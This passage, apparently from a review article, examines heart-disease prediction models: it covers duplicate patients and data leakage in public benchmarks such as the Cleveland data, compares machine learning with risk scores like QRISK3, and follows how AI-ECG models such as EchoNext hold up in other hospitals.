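Other copies contain the same patients more than once. Simmons showed that Statlog, a heart dataset of 270 patients that researchers often treat as separate, is a subset of the Cleveland data, and Pattabhi matched every one of its rows to a Cleveland patient. Hasan et al. cite a study that reached 97% accuracy on both datasets, but the second result is not an independent replication because the datasets share patients.

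Larger files often combine these sources. *Heart-Disease-Dataset-(Comprehensive)* (Stewart, 2022) adds Statlog to the data from Cleveland and the other three sites, making 1,190 records in which 270 patients appear twice. If a researcher randomly puts 80% of the rows into training, more than a third of the test rows will have an exact copy in the training set. Another Kaggle file, with 386,000 downloads, has 1,025 rows but only 302 different patients, so after a random split almost every test patient also appears in the training set. *Feature elimination and stacking framework for accurate heart disease detection* (2024) tripled 297 Cleveland records to 891 by copying them. Copying adds no information, and unless all three copies of a patient stay on the same side of the split, the model is tested on patients it was trained on.

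The Kaggle user fedesoriano, in *Heart Failure Prediction Dataset* (2021), removed 272 duplicates from the 1,190 records, which left 918. Arifen (2026), in *Heart Disease Clinical Dataset for Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare Research*, posted on Mendeley Data on 22 June 2026, describes information "collected from 918 patients" and mentions no earlier source. This dataset has the same 11 predictors as the Kaggle file and the same name for the outcome. The two are very likely identical, though only a row-by-row comparison could prove it. Anyone who trained a model on the 2021 file and used the 2026 one for external validation would probably be testing the model on its own training patients without knowing it.

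### How data leakage produced an accuracy of 99%

Duplicates are one form of data leakage, in which information from the test patients reaches the model during training and inflates its score. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) measured several forms on eight datasets, none of them about heart disease. Using the test data to help choose the predictors raised accuracy by an average of 1.9 percentage points, and duplicates raised it by 1.2. Putting variables on a common scale before splitting the data also breaks textbook rules, but it made almost no difference. A severe leak can raise accuracy by far more than these averages.

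*Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction* (Iacobescu, Marina and colleagues, 2024) uses a different public source, the 2021 round of a telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The outcome is whether people report having heart disease, so a model trained on it learns to recognise people who already have a diagnosis. After cleaning, the dataset had 306,939 records, about 8% of them from people who reported heart disease.

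Algorithms often miss members of a group this small, so the team balanced the data with a method called SMOTE-ENN. SMOTE takes two similar people with the disease and creates an artificial patient whose values lie between theirs. ENN then deletes records whose diagnosis differs from that of their closest neighbours. The number of records with heart disease rose from 24,803 to 276,559, so at least 251,756 of the 472,485 records in the balanced data, more than half, were artificial. ENN also removed the records of about 86,000 people without heart disease, presumably those who most resembled the patients.

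According to the paper, the team set aside 30% of the records for testing only after this. The test set therefore contained invented patients generated from real patients in the training set, or from the same real patients as invented ones in the training set. It also lacked many of the hardest real cases. The most accurate algorithm was k-nearest neighbours, which here classified each person by looking up the two most similar people in the training data. This method is especially likely to benefit from near-copies. Its accuracy was 99.06%, and Iacobescu and colleagues suggested that integrating it into healthcare systems could improve early diagnosis.

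Eltawil et al. (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, rebuilt the analysis and then repeated it in the right order, setting the test patients aside first and balancing only the training data. They used SMOTE-ENN again in one version and randomly left out people without heart disease in another.

| Accuracy | As published | Rebuilt, balancing first | Split first, SMOTE-ENN | Split first, people left out |
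|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 99% | 92% | 77% | 66% |
| Random forest | 94% | 95% | 84% | 75% |
| Gradient boosting | 95% | 95% | 87% | 74% |
| Logistic regression | 88% | 85% | 68% | 76% |

The rebuilt nearest-neighbour model reached 92%, below the original 99%, so the reconstruction explains only part of that score. The drop from 92% to 77% is the better measure of how much the order of the steps affected accuracy.

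None of the corrected models is as accurate as a rule that answers "no" for everyone, which scores 92% here but detects nobody with heart disease. Balancing makes a model flag more people, which lowers its accuracy but can detect more of those who have the disease, so a model that scores below 92% may still be useful.

Iacobescu and colleagues replied two days later in *Reply to Eltawil et al. Comment on Iacobescu et al* (2026), accepting that the near-perfect results "should not be retained as valid". They reran the analysis, splitting the data first, and the nearest-neighbour model had an accuracy of 80%, an AUC of 0.714 and an F1-score (a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value) of 0.27. These figures and the 8% prevalence imply that, out of 1,000 people, the model would find about 37 of the 81 with heart disease and wrongly flag about 156 others. An earlier team,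 cited in the original paper, had reached an AUC of 0.837 on the same survey with logistic regression.

The reply disputes some of the other criticisms. Eltawil et al. had called it suspicious that the tuned model used only two neighbours in such a large dataset. The reply argues that this cannot be a sign of leakage, because the corrected model also uses two neighbours and gets ordinary results. It is right that a small number of neighbours proves nothing by itself. But ordinary results are to be expected once the near-copies have been removed, so the new figures do not count against Eltawil et al.'s explanation. The reply also maintains that the study's main conclusions about the algorithms still hold. However, the original paper's main conclusion was that nearest neighbours performed best, and in the corrected results random forests and gradient boosting do better.

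Leakage can also come from the predictors. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) examined the 2022 and 2023 rounds of the same survey and traced the high accuracies in the literature to two items that reflect events after the diagnosis and so partly reveal it. Without these items, a simple, interpretable model did as well as the most complex ones.

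Fixing the ordering problem takes no extra work. *Machine Learning for Coronary Heart Disease Prediction* (2026), which uses the Cleveland data, split the patients first and then balanced and scaled only the training set. This gives a fair score for patients like those in the dataset, but it does not make the dataset more representative of the patients seen in clinics.

### What the datasets are still good for

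The Cleveland data remain a good teaching set because they are small, free and real, and students can now learn from their faults too. They are also useful for testing new software, because the results can be compared with known ones. Pattabhi's logistic regression, for example, had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.91 in five-fold cross-validation. If a new method scores well below this, it probably has a bug, and if it scores close to 1, there is probably data leakage.

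The data from all four sites can also still be used for their original purpose. Researchers studying why models fail in new hospitals can train a model on the Cleveland data and test it on the data from Budapest, Long Beach and Switzerland, provided they leave out Statlog and correct the chest-pain labels. Because there are so few patients and care has changed so much since the 1980s, the results would be more useful for understanding methods than for judging any model a doctor might use.

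Researchers could test directly whether a high benchmark score predicts how well a model performs on today's patients. They would take a few dozen published Cleveland models and run them, without changing their formulas or thresholds, on several thousand consecutive patients with new chest pain at clinics that had no part in building the models. If the models that rank highest on Cleveland also ranked highest there, the benchmark would have some value as a first filter. The comparison should include plain logistic regression and the current European pre-test model, and it should report calibration and net benefit as well as AUC. Many of these patients would have no reason to undergo angiography, so a CT scan of the coronary arteries would have to be the reference standard. Models that need a thallium scan could be included only if the clinics paid for the scans.

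## Whether machine learning predicts heart disease better than established risk scores

Long before machine learning, doctors had formulas for estimating the chance that a healthy person would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years. These risk scores are free, familiar and fairly accurate, so a new model has to predict better to be worth adopting. When both methods use the same facts about the same patients, machine learning usually predicts only slightly better, and in some tests it predicts worse. Models that use a patient's whole medical record have shown larger gains, but so far the evidence for them comes from the teams that built them.

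### How a ten-year risk score leads to treatment

The best-known early scores came from the Framingham Heart Study, which began following residents of a Massachusetts town in 1948. These scores combine a few risk factors such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. Britain's QRISK3, built from family doctors' records, uses just over 20 variables, including ethnicity, neighbourhood deprivation and kidney disease. SCORE2, the European score, has separate versions for four groups of countries with different levels of risk. In 2023 the American Heart Association published the PREVENT equations, which add kidney function, leave out race and predict heart failure as well as heart attack and stroke.

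Most such scores use Cox regression, which estimates how much each risk factor multiplies the rate at which people have heart attacks and strokes. In simplified form:

ten-year risk = 1 − S^R

A person's ten-year risk is 1 − S^R, where S is the share of people with average risk factors who stay free of disease for ten years, and R is the person's rate of disease divided by the average rate. Suppose S is 0.94, and a man's smoking multiplies his rate by 1.6 while his blood pressure multiplies it by 1.25. R is then 1.6 × 1.25, or 2, and his risk is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%.

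British guidelines recommend offering a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, to people with a ten-year risk of 10% or more. The 2013 US guideline set the threshold at 7.5%. Treatment is based on risk because statins and blood pressure drugs cut risk by about the same proportion in everyone, as Rao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refined selection of individuals for preventive cardiovascular disease treatment*. If a statin cut risk by a quarter, it would prevent five events among 100 people with a 20% risk, but only one among 100 people with a 4% risk.

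Scores go out of date as heart disease becomes rarer or more common. They are usually recalibrated, which in the simplest form means replacing S with an up-to-date local figure and keeping the risk factors' weights. If S rose to 0.96, the man's risk would fall to 7.8%, and he would no longer reach the British threshold. The ranking of patients, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same. SCORE2's developers adjusted it to each of its four regions in this way, and *Prediction of individual lifetime cardiovascular risk and potential treatment benefit* (Hageman, Kaptoge and colleagues, 2024) also recalibrated a lifetime risk model to four European regions. Recalibration can change treatment for many people with very little effort, so a new model should be compared with a recalibrated score.

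### What machine learning adds

Machine learning can add interactions, where the effect of one risk factor depends on another. In regression, a statistician has to put them in by hand. The older scores contain some. The 2013 US score, for example, lets the effect of cholesterol vary with age. A decision tree finds interactions automatically because it splits patients into groups by one variable at a time, so it can split them by age and then by smoking within an age group. Random forests average many such trees, and gradient boosting builds them one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Neural networks pass the variables through layers of simple calculations, which together can fit curves and combinations that nobody specified.

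These methods can also handle far more variables. TRisk, the model that Rao and colleagues built at Oxford, draws on 3,858 diagnoses, 390 categories of medicine, 1,439 laboratory tests and 679 procedures.

TRisk is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, so it can also use the order of events. It processes a medical record as a chatbot processes text, with each diagnosis or prescription in place of a word and the patient's age attached to each. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025) trained another transformer, Delphi-2M, on data from 402,799 people in the UK Biobank research cohort to predict which diagnosis a person will get next and when (*Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*). In its predictions, septicaemia raises the risk of death sharply but briefly, while cancer raises it for years. A score that records each past illness only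 as yes or no would treat an infection last month and one ten years ago alike.

Models that use more of the medical record also learn patterns in how staff record data. In one British study, a neural network treated a missing body mass index as a sign of lower risk, presumably because doctors often don't weigh patients who look healthy. The missing value improves prediction only as long as doctors keep that habit.

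### The evidence for a gain

The study developers cite most is *Can machine-learning improve cardiovascular risk prediction using routine clinical data?* (Weng, Reps and colleagues, 2017). It used the records of 378,256 patients of British family practices to compare the 2013 US score, which uses eight variables, with four algorithms that had 30. The table gives the results at the 7.5% threshold for the 82,989 patients the team kept back for testing.

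| Model | AUC | Future cases flagged, of 7,404 |
|---|---|---|
| US risk score | 0.728 | 4,643 |
| Random forest | 0.745 | 4,834 |
| Logistic regression | 0.760 | 4,967 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.761 | 4,997 |
| Neural network | 0.764 | 4,998 |

The neural network and the US score each flagged about 27,100 people, but the neural network flagged 355 more who went on to have a heart attack, stroke or related disease. Logistic regression, using the same 30 variables, flagged 324 more than the US score. So without a neural network, adding variables and fitting the formula to British patients produced about nine-tenths of the gain.

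Weng and colleagues count logistic regression as machine learning, but many statisticians count it as the conventional method, so the same result can support either side. The study also reports no calibration, and its case counts are inconsistent. Subtracting the training group's future cases from the whole cohort's leaves 5,483 for the test group, but the paper reports 7,404.

The difference was even smaller in *Pre-existing and machine learning-based models for cardiovascular risk prediction* (2021), a Korean study of 222,998 adults, in which a neural network had an AUC of 0.751 and the US score had an AUC of 0.738.

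*Machine learning based prediction models for cardiovascular disease risk* (Liu, Krentz and colleagues, 2024) combined results from 20 studies that used health records. Random forests had an average AUC of 0.865 and deep learning (neural networks with many layers) 0.847, against 0.765 for conventional risk scores. These averages mean little because the results varied so much, and over 99% of that variation reflected differences between the studies rather than chance. Where a study reported several versions of a model, the reviewers used the best one. They also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished.

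AUCs from different studies are hard to compare because the patients differ. QRISK3 had an AUC of 0.831 in Rao and colleagues' study, which included adults from the age of 25, and 0.735 in a later study that started at 40. Including younger adults makes it easier to rank patients correctly. The difference between QRISK3's two AUCs is about as large as the advantage of random forests in the meta-analysis.

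TRisk provides the strongest evidence for a real gain, because Rao and colleagues tested it and QRISK3 on the same patients. They trained TRisk on 2.2 million adults in England and tested both models on 747,076 others, from practices that had supplied no training data. TRisk's C-index, a version of the AUC for patients followed for different lengths of time, was 0.910, compared with 0.831 for QRISK3. The next table shows what this would mean for treatment.

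| Per 1,000 adults | Flagged for treatment | Events among those flagged | Events missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRISK3, 10% threshold | 272 | 36 | 9 |
| TRisk, 10% threshold | 216 | 39 | 5 |
| QRISK3, 15% threshold | 187 | 29 | 15 |
| TRisk, 15% threshold | 178 | 37 | 8 |

Doctors using TRisk at a 15% threshold would treat about a third fewer people than doctors using QRISK3 at a 10% threshold, without missing more events.

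TRisk's advantage over QRISK3 would probably be smaller in practice. Half the patients had less than 2.5 years of follow-up, so relatively few were observed for close to ten years, and the counts in the table are not corrected for this. Because so many of the events came early, TRisk may partly have recognised people whose doctors were already investigating their symptoms. Cholesterol readings were missing for 73% of patients and blood pressure for 39%, so QRISK3 was given estimated values, whereas a doctor using it in a consultation would normally measure them.

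Rao and colleagues also gave QRISK3's variables to an ordinary neural network, which scored 0.846. Using a more flexible method fitted to local data therefore added 0.015. Switching to the full record and a transformer added the other 0.064. They did not try regression on the full record, so it is unclear how much of the 0.064 gain depended on the transformer.

### What happens when the information is the same

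Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) collected 282 comparisons between logistic regression and machine learning from 71 medical studies, in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two methods performed equally well on average. In the 137 with a high risk of bias, machine learning did better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81. This suggests that much of machine learning's apparent advantage came from flawed comparisons.

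The review is limited evidence about today's models. The confidence interval around its estimate of zero difference is still compatible with machine learning raising an AUC from 0.75 to 0.78. Flexible methods need a lot of data, but half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer. None tested anything like a transformer trained on millions of records.

A newer comparison had plenty of data. Liu, Krentz and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking survival machine learning models for 10-year cardiovascular disease risk prediction*, gave QRISK3's variables to five machine-learning methods and to Cox regression, using the records of 469,496 patients in England. They first tested the models on a random share of the records, and then on practices in London, which they had kept out of the training. The London patients were poorer on average, and about a third belonged to ethnic minorities. These are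 the AUCs:

| Model | Men, random test | Men, London | Women, random test | Women, London |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.721 | 0.723 | 0.758 | 0.766 |
| Random survival forest | 0.732 | 0.704 | 0.771 | 0.730 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.719 | 0.705 | 0.749 | 0.740 |
| Extreme gradient boosting | 0.732 | 0.708 | 0.765 | 0.739 |
| DeepSurv (neural network) | 0.727 | 0.716 | 0.751 | 0.764 |
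| DeepHit (neural network) | 0.729 | 0.722 | 0.762 | 0.766 |

The random survival forest, a random forest adapted to predict when events happen, was the best model in the random test but the worst in London, where none of the five beat Cox regression. The paper concludes that machine learning outperforms conventional approaches, but this is true only of the random test.

Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to London's different ethnic mix. Leakage may also have contributed. Patients could enter the data more than once, at different ages, and the team describes splitting records at random, so the same person could have been in both the training and the test data. As with the duplicates in the heart disease benchmarks, this overlap would raise the test scores of tree-based methods most, and the gain would disappear in London.

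The same group then tried a language model in *Estimating 10-Year Cardiovascular Disease Risk in Primary Prevention* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025), turning risk factors into sentences and feeding them to a transformer along with the numbers. The model's AUC in London was 0.736 for men and 0.775 for women, about 0.01 higher than Cox regression, though the two London samples differed somewhat. Its predicted risks look badly calibrated. The Brier score, the average squared gap between predicted risk and outcome (lower is better), was 0.130 for men. If about 10% of the men had an event, as in the group's other study, predicting 10% for every man would have scored 0.09.

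Delphi-2M predicted cardiovascular disease about as well as the risk scores doctors already use, even though it had no blood pressure or cholesterol readings. The comparison covered predictions only up to two years ahead, so it provides little evidence about ten-year risk.

These studies suggest that the choice of algorithm matters much less than the data it uses. With the standard risk factors, Cox regression predicts about as well as any other method. If machine learning has a large advantage, it probably comes from using records that the standard scores leave out.

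### Equally accurate models can disagree about a patient

In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) applied 19 prediction methods to 3.6 million patients in England and checked whether they predicted the same risk for each person. The models performed almost equally well on the usual measures, with AUCs of about 0.87, but their predictions for individuals differed. Patients with a risk of about 10% according to QRISK3 had risks of 2.9% to 9.2% according to a random forest, and 2.4% to 7.2% according to a neural network. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would fall below 7.5% with another model.

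Part of the disagreement came from censored patients, those who leave a practice or reach the end of the study before ten years are up. Some algorithms count them as healthy. Suppose the true ten-year risk is 10%, spread evenly over time, and half of 1,000 patients move away after five years. The records will contain 50 events among those who stayed and 25 among those who left, so a model that ignores censoring will estimate the risk at 7.5%. Li and colleagues found that such models substantially underestimated risk. TRisk and the models in the London comparison all avoid this mistake by using methods that allow for censoring.

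Models would still give some patients different risks even if they all handled censoring correctly. One model may estimate a woman's risk from women of her age and blood pressure, and another from women who also share her kidney disease and postcode. Both can be right on average for those groups and still produce different estimates for her. A doctor cannot tell from the AUC which estimate to believe. Older scores such as QRISK3 and Framingham can also give the same patient different risks for this reason.

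### How many treatment decisions a small gain would change

In Weng and colleagues' study, the neural network's AUC was 0.004 higher than logistic regression's, so it would correctly rank four more of every 1,000 pairs of patients. At the treatment threshold, it flagged 31 more future cases among 82,989 people. If all 31 took a statin that cut their risk by a quarter, about eight would avoid an event over ten years.

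The number is small because a new risk estimate changes treatment only if it moves a person across the treatment threshold. A person whose estimated risk goes from 2% to 3%, or from 25% to 30%, gets the same advice as before, although both changes may improve the AUC.

The larger gap between the neural network and the US score, 0.036, corresponds to 355 extra cases and about 89 events avoided. TRisk's reported advantage over QRISK3 is even larger. In a population of the same size, at the 10% threshold, it would flag about 250 more future cases and spare about 4,600 people treatment. Gains of that size would justify the work of installing a new model if they held up elsewhere.

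These are net figures, so the number of people reclassified can be much larger. If a new model moved 1,000 future cases above the threshold and 969 others below it, the net gain would also be 31, but treatment would have changed for almost 2,000 people who were going to fall ill. Li and colleagues' results suggest that such swaps are common. A hospital that replaces its risk score for a tiny gain in AUC may have to explain to many patients why they should start or stop taking tablets.

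### A checklist that every model failed

Cai, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, reviewed the literature up to July 2021 and found 486 models in 79 articles. Developers had tested 103 of them on outside data, but no independent team had tested any. Independent testing was impossible for 212 models because the articles gave no code, formula or settings. Only 90 models came with a calibration plot. Logistic regression was the most common algorithm among these models, which were all described as AI.

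The reviewers rated every model with PROBAST, a checklist for judging whether a study's design could have distorted its results. Its 20 questions cover the participants, predictors, outcome and statistical analysis. A high risk of bias in any one of these areas normally makes the model high risk overall. The reviewers found a high risk of bias in the statistical analysis of all 486 models, so they rated every model high risk overall.

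According to Cai and colleagues, the main reason was that researchers ignored competing risks or didn't report how they handled them. A patient who dies of cancer in year three can't have a heart attack in year eight, and a model that overlooks this will overestimate the risk of heart disease, particularly in old people.

Cai and colleagues wonder whether the checklist is too strict for AI. They suggest that some algorithms might offset competing risks through a "black box" effect, but this seems implausible because an algorithm can't account for deaths missing from its training data. Their objection to the question about whether the model's published weights match the analysis is stronger, since a random forest has no such weights. They also doubt that the usual rule for the number of patients per variable suits machine learning. They may be right, but flexible methods generally need more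 patients than regression, so a suitable rule would probably be stricter.

An overall rating can't help anyone choose between models if it is the same for all of them. The ratings for each area are more helpful: 83% of the models had problems with predictors, 33% with participants and 11% with outcomes. There is also evidence that the overall rating is informative when some models pass. Venema, Wessler and colleagues (2021), in *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment tool (PROBAST) using a short form*, applied a six-question version to 556 externally validated cardiovascular models and rated 95% of them at high risk of bias. In new patients, the high-risk models typically lost about 12% of their discrimination above chance, while the few low-risk models lost about 1%. So a high-risk rating is a useful warning even though nearly every model gets one, and the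 few models rated low risk are worth looking for.

Research methods have improved in some ways since 2021. In 2025, Moons, Damen and colleagues published a new version of the checklist, *PROBAST+AI*, with separate assessments of how a model was built and how it was tested. The best recent studies handle censoring, report calibration and test their models in places that supplied no training data. Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M on 1.9 million people in Denmark without retraining it, and its average AUC across all diseases was 0.67, compared with 0.69 in Britain. A version of TRisk that predicts deaths among heart failure patients also worked well on American records, according to *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* (2026). That is encouraging, though predicting death in people who are already ill is a different task from predicting a first heart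 attack.

In all these cases the developers tested their own models, and most other studies test their models less thoroughly. *Artificial Intelligence for Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (Parizad, Hatwal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 48 studies published up to October 2025. Few had used external validation, and most reported an AUC without checking calibration.

### A head-to-head test

A fair test would separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the information it uses. An independent team would build four models on the same patients, using regression and a transformer, each once with the standard risk factors and once with the full record. Regression can handle thousands of variables with methods that shrink the less useful weights towards zero. The team would compare all four models with the existing score, recalibrated to the local population.

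Using existing records, the team could give the models only what doctors had recorded by, say, 2014, and compare the predictions with what had happened to the patients by 2024. The test patients should come from regions and countries that supplied no training data, and enough of them should have blood pressure and cholesterol measurements on record to test the older score fairly. A second analysis could leave the usual gaps in the records, since a model that screens whole practices automatically would have to work with incomplete data.

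Besides AUC, the team should report calibration, net benefit at the thresholds doctors use, and how many people doctors would treat and how many events they would miss if they followed each model. It should also train each model several times and check whether each patient's predicted risk stays the same. Before starting, it should decide what gain would be worthwhile, such as treating 20 fewer people per 1,000 without missing any more events.

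If the transformer predicted best only when it had the full record, and regression on the same record did much worse, the case for machine learning would be strong. If regression did equally well, health systems could get most of the benefit from a formula that is easier to check. If neither was clearly more accurate than the recalibrated score, doctors should keep the score and update it more often.

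## How accurate models that read electrocardiograms are, and whether the accuracy carries over

The largest gains over the old risk scores came from giving models more information, and AI-ECG models use the electrocardiogram, which those scores ignore. The best of these models rank patients well in the hospitals where developers built them and somewhat less well elsewhere. But nearly all the evidence comes from patients whose doctors had already ordered a heart scan. Among people with no sign of heart disease, most of those a model flags would be healthy.

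### How developers train a model on stored tracings

Developers start by searching hospital records for patients who had both an electrocardiogram and an echocardiogram. The two tests have to be close together, because the heart can change in between. Mayo Clinic's first model used pairs up to 14 days apart, according to the German review *Artificial intelligence-based ECG analysis* (2022). PRESENT-SHD, described in *Ensemble Deep Learning Algorithm for Structural Heart Disease Screening Using Electrocardiographic Images* (2025), used pairs up to 30 days apart, and EchoNext used pairs up to a year apart.

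The echocardiogram supplies the label, the answer the model has to learn. If the model is meant to find weak hearts, every tracing from a patient with an ejection fraction below the chosen cut-off is labelled "yes" and every other tracing "no". Developers then divide the patients into three groups for training, tuning and final testing. For a model of how well the heart relaxes and fills, Lee, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled ECG for left ventricular diastolic function and filling pressure*, used 98,736 patients for training, 21,963 for tuning and 98,763 for testing.

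Most of these models are convolutional networks, which work directly on the recorded voltages. A standard tracing has 12 leads, which measure the heart's electrical activity from different angles for ten seconds. EchoNext-Mini, a smaller public version of EchoNext, uses 250 readings a second from each lead, or 30,000 numbers per tracing. It also uses the patient's age and sex and five standard measurements, such as the heart rate.

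The network slides short filters along the tracing. Each filter is a list of weights. The computer multiplies these weights by neighbouring voltages and adds the products. For example, with the weights −1, 0 and 1, the sum is large where the voltage rises steeply and zero where the line is flat. The weights start random. During training, the computer compares each predicted probability with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Later layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they can respond to the shape of a whole heartbeat.

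The model outputs a probability of disease for each patient. Developers use the tuning group to choose a threshold, such as one that detects 90% of patients with the disease, and then run the finished model on the test group.

### Why a tracing might reveal a bad valve

An electrocardiogram records the heart's electrical activity, so it can show valve disease only indirectly. A narrowed valve makes the heart muscle pump against higher pressure, and a leaking one makes it pump extra blood. *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease* (2025) explains that over time this strain enlarges the heart's chambers and slows the electrical signal, which alters the tracing. Cardiologists know some of these changes, such as the tall waves of a thickened left ventricle, but miss many cases by eye. A neural network can combine many small deviations that would each look normal alone.

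Elias, EchoNext's lead developer, told Physics World that after reading more than 10,000 tracings he still "can't look at an ECG and see what an AI model is seeing". Software can highlight the parts of a tracing that influenced a prediction, but according to *Detecting Structural Heart Disease from Electrocardiograms via a Generalized Additive Model* (2026), the highlighted parts often match no feature a cardiologist would recognise.

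The biological explanation is plausible, but nobody can confirm that a given model relies on it. A network could also learn that tracings from one ward or type of recorder tend to come from sicker patients, just as much of the hip-fracture model's score came from hospital details. Testing the model in other hospitals is the main protection against this.

### Mayo's model for weak hearts

Attia, Kapa and colleagues (2019) at Mayo Clinic published the study that established the method, *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram*. They trained a network on 44,959 patients to detect an ejection fraction of 35% or less, and tested it on about 53,000 others. The AUC was 0.93, the sensitivity 86.3% and the specificity 85.7%. (The German review gives the sensitivity as 93%. That is probably a copying error, because the accuracy it reports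 is lower than both its sensitivity and its specificity, which is impossible.)

This is almost the same as the 86% test in the earlier worked example, so despite the AUC of 0.93, the positive predictive value would again be about 35% in the clinic and 6% in the general population. Mayo researchers later tested the model's effect on diagnosis in the EAGLE trial.

### EchoNext

EchoNext covers more diseases. *Emerging Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2026) lists what its developers counted as structural heart disease:

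- an ejection fraction of 45% or less
- a left ventricular wall at least 1.3 cm thick
- a moderately or severely weak right ventricle
- high blood pressure in the lungs
- moderate or severe valve disease
- a moderate or large build-up of fluid around the heart.

Combining conditions raises the positive predictive value, because more of the people tested have at least one of them. But a positive result could then mean a failing valve or a slightly thick heart wall, which need very different care.

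Poterucha, Jing and colleagues (2025), writing in *Nature*, built the model from more than a million pairs of tests from over 230,000 patients at eight hospitals in and around New York. Its AUC was 0.85 at those hospitals and 0.78 to 0.80 at outside hospitals. Some of the drop may have occurred only because patients elsewhere were harder to tell apart.

The developers also compared EchoNext with 13 cardiologists who tried to detect structural heart disease from the tracings. EchoNext was right 77% of the time and the cardiologists 64%, according to Columbia DBMI's *AI Tool Designed To Catch Hidden Heart Disease Receives FDA Approval*. Medical Dialogues' *AI ECG Tool Detects Hidden Heart Disease More Accurately Than Doctors* reports that the cardiologists were right 69% of the time when they could see EchoNext's score. Columbia says the test covered 3,200 electrocardiograms, but other reports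 give the number as 150, so the larger figure may count individual readings. If there were 150 tracings, the 95% confidence interval around 77% would be about 70% to 83%.

The comparison is good evidence that the model extracts more diagnostic information from a tracing than cardiologists do, but weak evidence that it is the better diagnostician. ICNS points out that the cardiologists had no full medical history and could not examine the patients. Doctors also don't normally diagnose valve disease from an electrocardiogram, and Elias was taught that it can't be done.

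In a more realistic test, the developers ran EchoNext on nearly 85,000 patients who had never had an echocardiogram. It marked more than 7,500 of them (9%) as high-risk. Over the next year, doctors who did not know the results sent 55% of the high-risk patients for an echocardiogram. Nearly three-quarters of those scanned had structural disease, twice the usual rate for a first echocardiogram.

The positive predictive value of three-quarters applies only to flagged patients who had the scan, and 45% of those flagged never had it. For everyone the model flagged, the value would be about 40% if none of the unscanned patients had the disease, and nearly 75% if they had it as often as the scanned patients. The true value is probably somewhere in between, because doctors presumably scanned the patients who seemed more ill. Columbia estimates that scanning the rest could have produced about 2,000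 more diagnoses, but this assumes that they had the disease as often as the scanned patients.

In a pilot, the developers then invited people for scans based on the model's score, and 73% of the high-risk participants had previously unrecognised structural heart disease. This is better evidence than the silent run because the model's score, rather than a doctor's suspicion, prompted the scans. But the pilot was small, and Medical Dialogues does not break the result down by disease.

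Elias's company, Pathway Labs, told Medical Economics that studies have validated the model at more than 20 hospitals and in 500,000 patients in the United States and Canada. Many of those studies involved the developers, but the public release of EchoNext-Mini let outsiders run their own test.

### An independent test in Boston

In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) applied EchoNext-Mini, without retraining it, to 45,878 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. They also ran it on the developers' test patients and reproduced the published results, so mistakes in their setup are unlikely to explain any differences in the Boston results. The table shows some of the conditions the model is meant to detect.

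| Condition | AUC, New York | AUC, Boston | Average predicted risk, Boston | Patients with the condition, Boston |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ejection fraction 45% or less | 0.852 | 0.835 | 40% | 16% |
| Weak right ventricle | 0.866 | 0.837 | 36% | 6% |
| Leaking mitral valve | 0.806 | 0.806 | 37% | 9% |
| Narrowed aortic valve | 0.859 | 0.783 | 40% | 5% |
| Thick left ventricular wall | 0.734 | 0.679 | 42% | 22% |
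| Any structural disease | 0.820 | 0.790 | 44% | 47% |

The model's accuracy carried over fairly well for structural disease as a whole, but the results varied for single conditions. It distinguished patients with a leaking mitral valve from those without one as well in Boston as in New York, but lost much of its ability to detect a narrowed aortic valve. It was poor at detecting thickened heart walls in both cities, probably because mild thickening barely changes the tracing, though it did better when the thickening was severe.

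The model greatly overestimated the risk of individual conditions. On average, it gave patients a 40% chance of having a narrowed aortic valve, when 5% had one. It also overestimated risks in New York, so the error comes from the released model rather than the move to Boston. Its outputs look as if each condition affected about half of all patients.

The correction is simple:

corrected odds = predicted odds × q / (1 − q)

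Here q is the share of training patients who had the condition, and the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. A predicted risk of 40% means odds of 0.67. If q is 5%, the corrected odds are 0.67 × 0.053 = 0.035, a risk of about 3.4%. Otabor and colleagues found that this correction removed most of the error without any local echocardiograms.

The model might help a hospital with a long waiting list decide whom to scan first. If the Boston hospital could scan only a tenth of these patients and chose those with the highest scores, it would find 19% of the structural disease, compared with 10% if it chose at random. Of those scans, 90% would be positive. Real waiting lists are not random, as the paper notes, so the gain over current practice would be smaller.

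The positive predictive value of 90% would also fall in a healthier population. The same cut-off flagged about 2% of the Boston patients without structural disease. If it flagged the same share of disease-free people in a population where 5% had the disease, the positive predictive value would be about 35%, and the model would still miss four cases in five.

### Other countries and other machines

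Some models have stayed accurate in patients from other hospitals. *Deep Learning Applied to 12-Lead ECGs* (2026) describes one that detects hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an often inherited thickening of the heart muscle. Its AUC was 0.96 when Mayo researchers introduced it and 0.92 in a later test on patients from Bern, Oxford and Seoul. The accuracy probably carried over because this disease often changes the electrocardiogram strongly.

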